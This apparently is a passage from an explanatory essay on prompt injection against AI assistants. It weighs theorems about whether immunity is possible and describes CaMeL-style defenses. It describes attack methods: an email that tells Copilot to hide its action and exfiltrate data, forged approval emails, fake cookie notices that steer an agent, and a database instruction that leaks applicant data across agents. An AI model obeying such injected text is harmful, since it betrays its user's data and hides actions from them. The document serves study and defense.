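The victim of a successful attack may not notice it. In EchoLeak, the email told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Varonis says the web request that carried data out of Copilot looked like any other page request. Gray Swan's competition required attackers to hide the harm in most scenarios, and real attackers also have reason to hide it.

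Companies generally don't have to publish a weakness if they know of no attack that used it. Researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, so that they don't help criminals. Varonis and Microsoft knew about CoSnitch for eight months before the public did, and anyone who judged Copilot by published reports in July 2026 would have missed it. Some findings never reach the vendor. For example, Adversa didn't report a related jailbreak of Gemini to Google because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

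The effects of these gaps multiply. Suppose that attackers hijack 200 assistants in a year, 5% of the victims notice, a fifth of those report it, and half of the reports become public. On average, one case a year would become public, with a 37% chance of none in a given year. These percentages are invented, but they don't have to be extreme for 200 attacks to succeed without any becoming public.

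Attackers may also have had little reason to try. A criminal who can get into a mailbox with a stolen password doesn't need to attack the assistant that reads it, and there is little to steal through an assistant that can only summarize pages. Forcepoint points out that the impact of an injection grows with the AI system's privileges. As companies give assistants access to more accounts and let them make payments, attackers will have more to gain, even if the model stays the same.

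### How to get better field data

The most useful figures a vendor could publish are how many hostile texts its product has processed, how many its safeguards blocked, and how many contained instructions that the model followed. People would need to check samples of the texts labelled as attacks and of those labelled harmless, since the GitHub classifier made errors of both kinds. As in a test, readers also need to know how many of the attacks were distinct and how many targeted that product specifically.

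Decoys could catch thefts that nobody notices. A company could put a fake password in customers' mailboxes, with their consent, and watch for anyone trying to use it. Any attempt would indicate a theft, because nobody would have a legitimate reason to use the password. If 10,000 mailboxes each held such a password and nobody used one for a year, the upper limit on the share of mailboxes with a theft of this kind would be 0.03%. That share could be low simply because few people try. The decoys would also miss thieves who took other data or recognized the fake password.

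When a thief uses a decoy, the company still can't tell how the thief obtained it. To find out whether an injection was responsible, the company needs a record of what the assistant read and what it did next. Adversa recommends keeping such records for every session, including the exact details of each action. These records would contain private information, so an outside auditor might have to examine them in confidence.

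Governments could require vendors to report confirmed injections within a fixed period and publish the reports once a fix is available. Vendors should state in each report whether it concerns a demonstration, an attempt or a successful attack, and which model, safeguards and permissions were involved. They should also state how much activity they monitored and how, because vendors that monitor closely would find more cases and could look less secure than those that barely monitor.

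## Arguments that immunity is impossible, and guarantees by design

Some researchers think the way language models work rules out immunity. Others assume that a model can be fooled and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. Both groups reason from how a system is built, so their conclusions don't depend on which attacks testers tried.

### One stream of text

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting a visitor's text into a command written in the database language SQL. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it and return every customer's record. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a name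 to look up, whatever it contains.

A language model has no such gap. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the email, but the attacker may be able to type the same markers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared a collection of operators' instructions with 50,000 messages from users. Depending on the model family, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages. A model starts from the same list of numbers for a given token, whatever the token's source.

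David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but he argues that they can't fix it in a language model.

The argument shows that nothing forces a model to treat an email only as data, but not that the model will obey the email. Models can learn to distinguish instructions from data by position and context, and the falling attack success rates of 2026 suggest that they have become better at it. Anyone who claims that models can never learn this perfectly needs to prove it.

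### What the impossibility theorems prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The bad part starts with a tiny weight, α. Each sentence in the prompt that sounds more like the bad part shifts weight towards it, much as evidence shifts belief in Bayes' theorem. If β measures how much a typical sentence of this kind shifts the balance, there is a prompt of about

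(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad part, with ε as the remaining gap. For models in the Llama family, the researchers estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives one to seven sentences. Training that made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than a sentence and a half.

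The theorem assumes that the model contains a part that stays bad after any prompt. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so the researchers substituted models they had trained to behave badly. The main result is about jailbreaks, since the attacker writes the whole prompt. A second theorem is closer to prompt injection because trusted text comes before the attacker's. In that case an attack still exists, but the attack length needed to guarantee success grows in proportion to the length of the trusted text.

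Even the second theorem doesn't quite fit the example of the woman with the mailbox. Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a fixed score for how good or bad it is. But the same order to send her tax documents to a certain address is fine if she gave it and harmful if a stranger did. To cover injection, the theorem would need a score that depends on who gives the order.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge text by its meaning. They first apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will behave acceptably. The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so they add a second result for texts of limited length. This one assumes that the model can encode its output in any way an attacker asks and that the recipient can decode it. Any harmless-looking message might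 then be a forbidden one in encoded form, so a filter that must catch every forbidden message has to block everything.

This applies to prompt injection when the attacker wants to steal information. A hijacked assistant could send the tax documents disguised as a recipe, and the stranger who chose the code could read them. A filter that searches for a known secret, like the one that stopped 15,000 attacks in an earlier experiment, can't recognize every disguise. But the theorem doesn't show that the assistant will obey the stranger, and it has little bearing on harms that need no disguise, such as the resignation email. Glukhov and colleagues don't prove a similar limit for filters on what a model reads, although the encrypted web page that fooled Grok shows that such filters can fail. The researchers also describe how to avoid the limit on output filters by allowing only outputs from a list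 approved in advance, but this would make the model much less useful.

Pant and colleagues' theorem addresses prompt injection itself. They want a model's decisions to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. Training can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many possible encodings, and nothing in the model's architecture forces it to treat the rest the same way.

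They conclude from this that perfect prevention is "mathematically impossible", but the proof doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that training can't guarantee the right decision on an untried encoding, but it doesn't identify an encoding on which the model fails. Similarly, a child who has practised a few hundred sums may add every other pair of numbers correctly, even though the practice doesn't guarantee it. The property they chose also differs from immunity, because an assistant that forwarded the tax documents whenever an email asked, in any wording or code, would satisfy it. In their own small test, both models refused all five injections.

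Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an agent can't reliably both accept true claims and reject forged ones if it can't tell them apart. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the agent can't check the approval, a true claim and a forged one look identical, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It then pays a fraudster with probability *p* and refuses an honest colleague with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

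A human clerk with the same information would do no better. The theorem is about missing information, so it would still hold for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. It no longer applies once the agent can check the claim, for instance by asking the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that every system has such indistinguishable cases.

They also tested how well forged approvals work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant that ran on the same model and had no permission from its user to send anything. With up to 45 emails per scenario, the attacker got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission. The harm was often mild, such as an unauthorized confirmation, and the assistant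 had been told to act without asking when that seemed appropriate. A search of the user's sent mail would also have exposed many of the forgeries, so the assistant's failure to check does not show that checking was impossible.

### From "an attack exists" to "the system is unsafe"

Even a proof that a working attack exists wouldn't settle whether the woman should use her assistant. Anyone can break an encrypted file by trying every key, but with a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need over ten trillion years to try them all, so nobody worries about this attack.

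Attacks on language models might also come to take more effort than they are worth. *Twin Agent* (2026), which presents a design for protecting agents, observes that successful injections against the latest and strongest models seem to need fairly long texts. A long text won't fit in the title of a calendar entry, and a system can limit how much outside text reaches the part that takes actions. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that limiting prompt length could help, since under their theorem attacks must be longer against models that rarely misbehave to begin with.

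The comparison with encryption is weak in one respect, though, because an attacker can often learn from a failed injection how close it came, which isn't possible with a wrong key. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can use an optimization program to find the cases where it fails. The resources needed for an attack can also fall quickly when attackers get better models, as Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 4 Argon showed. Cryptographers base their estimates of those resources on decades of failed attempts, and nobody has a comparable record for a newly released language model.

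An expensive attack may still be profitable if the attacker can reuse it. A criminal wouldn't spend $50,000 on a text that opens one stranger's mailbox, but if the same text works on a million mailboxes, it costs five cents per mailbox.

How much this matters depends on what a single successful injection can do. A user can live with rare failures in an assistant that only summarizes newsletters, but if the assistant can empty a bank account, one successful injection can do serious harm even when the success rate is low. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

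### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what it can do when that happens. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the user's tax documents, because the stranger can't.

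Meta has proposed a looser rule. Access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and the ability to communicate externally are especially dangerous in combination, so an agent may have at most two of them in a session unless a person approves its actions. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called this helpful but incomplete, since researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two. An email assistant also needs all three to do its job.

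CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, allows all three but controls how information moves between them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. For example, the woman might ask her assistant to find her accountant's address in the accountant's last email and send her tax return there.

A first model, called the privileged model, sees this request but none of her emails. It writes a short program:

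1. Fetch the last email from the accountant.
2. Extract an email address from it.
3. Fetch the tax return.
4. Send the tax return to the address from step 2.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. For step 2 it calls a second model, the quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools and can return only an address. Suppose a stranger forges the accountant's email and hides an instruction in it to forward the whole mailbox and delete the evidence. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but the program has no step that forwards the mailbox or deletes anything, and the quarantined model can't add one. The program's steps are fixed before the untrusted text arrives, as with a parameterised query.

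The stranger can still change what goes into the gap by getting the quarantined model to return his address. To guard against this, the interpreter attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. The address's source is the email. The tax return's permitted readers are, say, the woman and her accountant, at the address in her contacts. Before step 4, a policy written in ordinary code checks whether the recipient may read the attachment. The stranger isn't on the list, so the interpreter doesn't send the tax return.

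If the accountant really has changed her address, the policy blocks that email too, because her new address isn't on the list. The woman would have to add it herself.

### The price in completed tasks

An agent that plans before seeing the data it will work with can't change that plan when it finds something unexpected. This matters little on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, where *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's drawbacks as comparatively modest.

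The overhead is much higher when an agent operates a computer through its screen, where a pop-up or an unfamiliar menu may appear at any step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such tasks by having the planner write branches for whatever the agent might see. An average plan needed 41 tool calls and about 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

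Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five plans worked. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt. Someone who can't tell which of five attempts succeeded, or can't undo the other four, should expect a rate closer to 28%.

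### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that the plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. No text that the agent reads later can add an action. The guarantee holds for any email, including one that uses an attack nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee assumes that the request comes from the user, the privileged model never receives untrusted text, and the interpreter works correctly. Protecting the data also requires accurate labels and sensible policies. The Claudy Day attack on Claude.ai would have violated the first assumption, because the hidden instructions arrived as part of the user's message, so a planner would have written them into the plan.

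Other attacks are possible even when every assumption holds. A hostile email can make the quarantined model return a false summary, so the woman may never learn about an important message. Some tasks also don't fit the design. If she asks the assistant to do whatever her accountant's email requests, the steps are in the untrusted text, so the planner can't write them in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object to isolating outside text because an agent that ignores every approval in an email will also ignore the genuine ones.

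Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. Plans for browser tasks usually include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen reported a cookie notice, so the interpreter followed that branch of the plan and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Every action was in the plan, and a policy could hardly have helped, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. The researchers also tried two defences, cross-checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks got past both.

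CaMeL's labelling also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, describes a case in which a program skips a step because of a secret value. CaMeL adds no label for the skipped step, even though skipping it reveals something about the secret. Most systems of this kind tolerate leaking a single yes-or-no answer in this way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove strong guarantees about information flow.

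### When protected agents work together

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator received a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. It asked a database agent for the data, had a quarantined model summarize it, and passed the summary to a notification agent.

The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans as they would have without it. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a plan that included the email to the attacker. The system as a whole had no guarantee,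 even though each agent had kept its own.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner never sees the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had switched off all policies, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the plan. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

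### What a proof adds to a test

The 0.2% result would look excellent in a system card, even though the researchers already knew of a hole in the three-agent design, a place where untrusted text became trusted. The benchmark's attacks rarely went through that hole, but an attacker who understood the design could aim for it every time.

Another of their experiments shows the reverse. They repeated a known attack in which public data tricks a database agent into opening a private database. With CaMeL on, the attack failed in all five trials. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, so the experiment is almost worthless as a test. But further attempts should still fail, even a million of them or those of a much better attacker, because the agent completes its plan before it reads the public data, and the plan contains no step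 that opens the private database.

Tests and proofs give different kinds of assurance. A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and any conclusion about other attacks depends on how similar they are to those. Trying more attacks makes a test stronger but adds nothing to a valid proof, because the proof already covers every attack that respects its assumptions. It does not cover attacks that break those assumptions.

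Nikolaou and colleagues use this kind of reasoning on individual plans. Before an agent acts, their software converts its plan into a map of all the paths the agent could take. A program called a model checker then examines every path for one that breaks a rule, such as a ban on messages to untrusted recipients. If it finds one, the planner has to revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

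No comparable proof exists for a model on its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists provably separating instructions from data inside a language model as an open research problem, and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. So a developer who claims that a model resists injection without such a system around it has to rely on tests.

Systems like CaMeL still need tests, which should target their assumptions. A tester could look for ways to insert text into the user's request, for tools that attach the wrong label, or for a second agent that treats data as instructions. Sending the quarantined model more hostile emails would reveal little, because the design already assumes that some will fool it.
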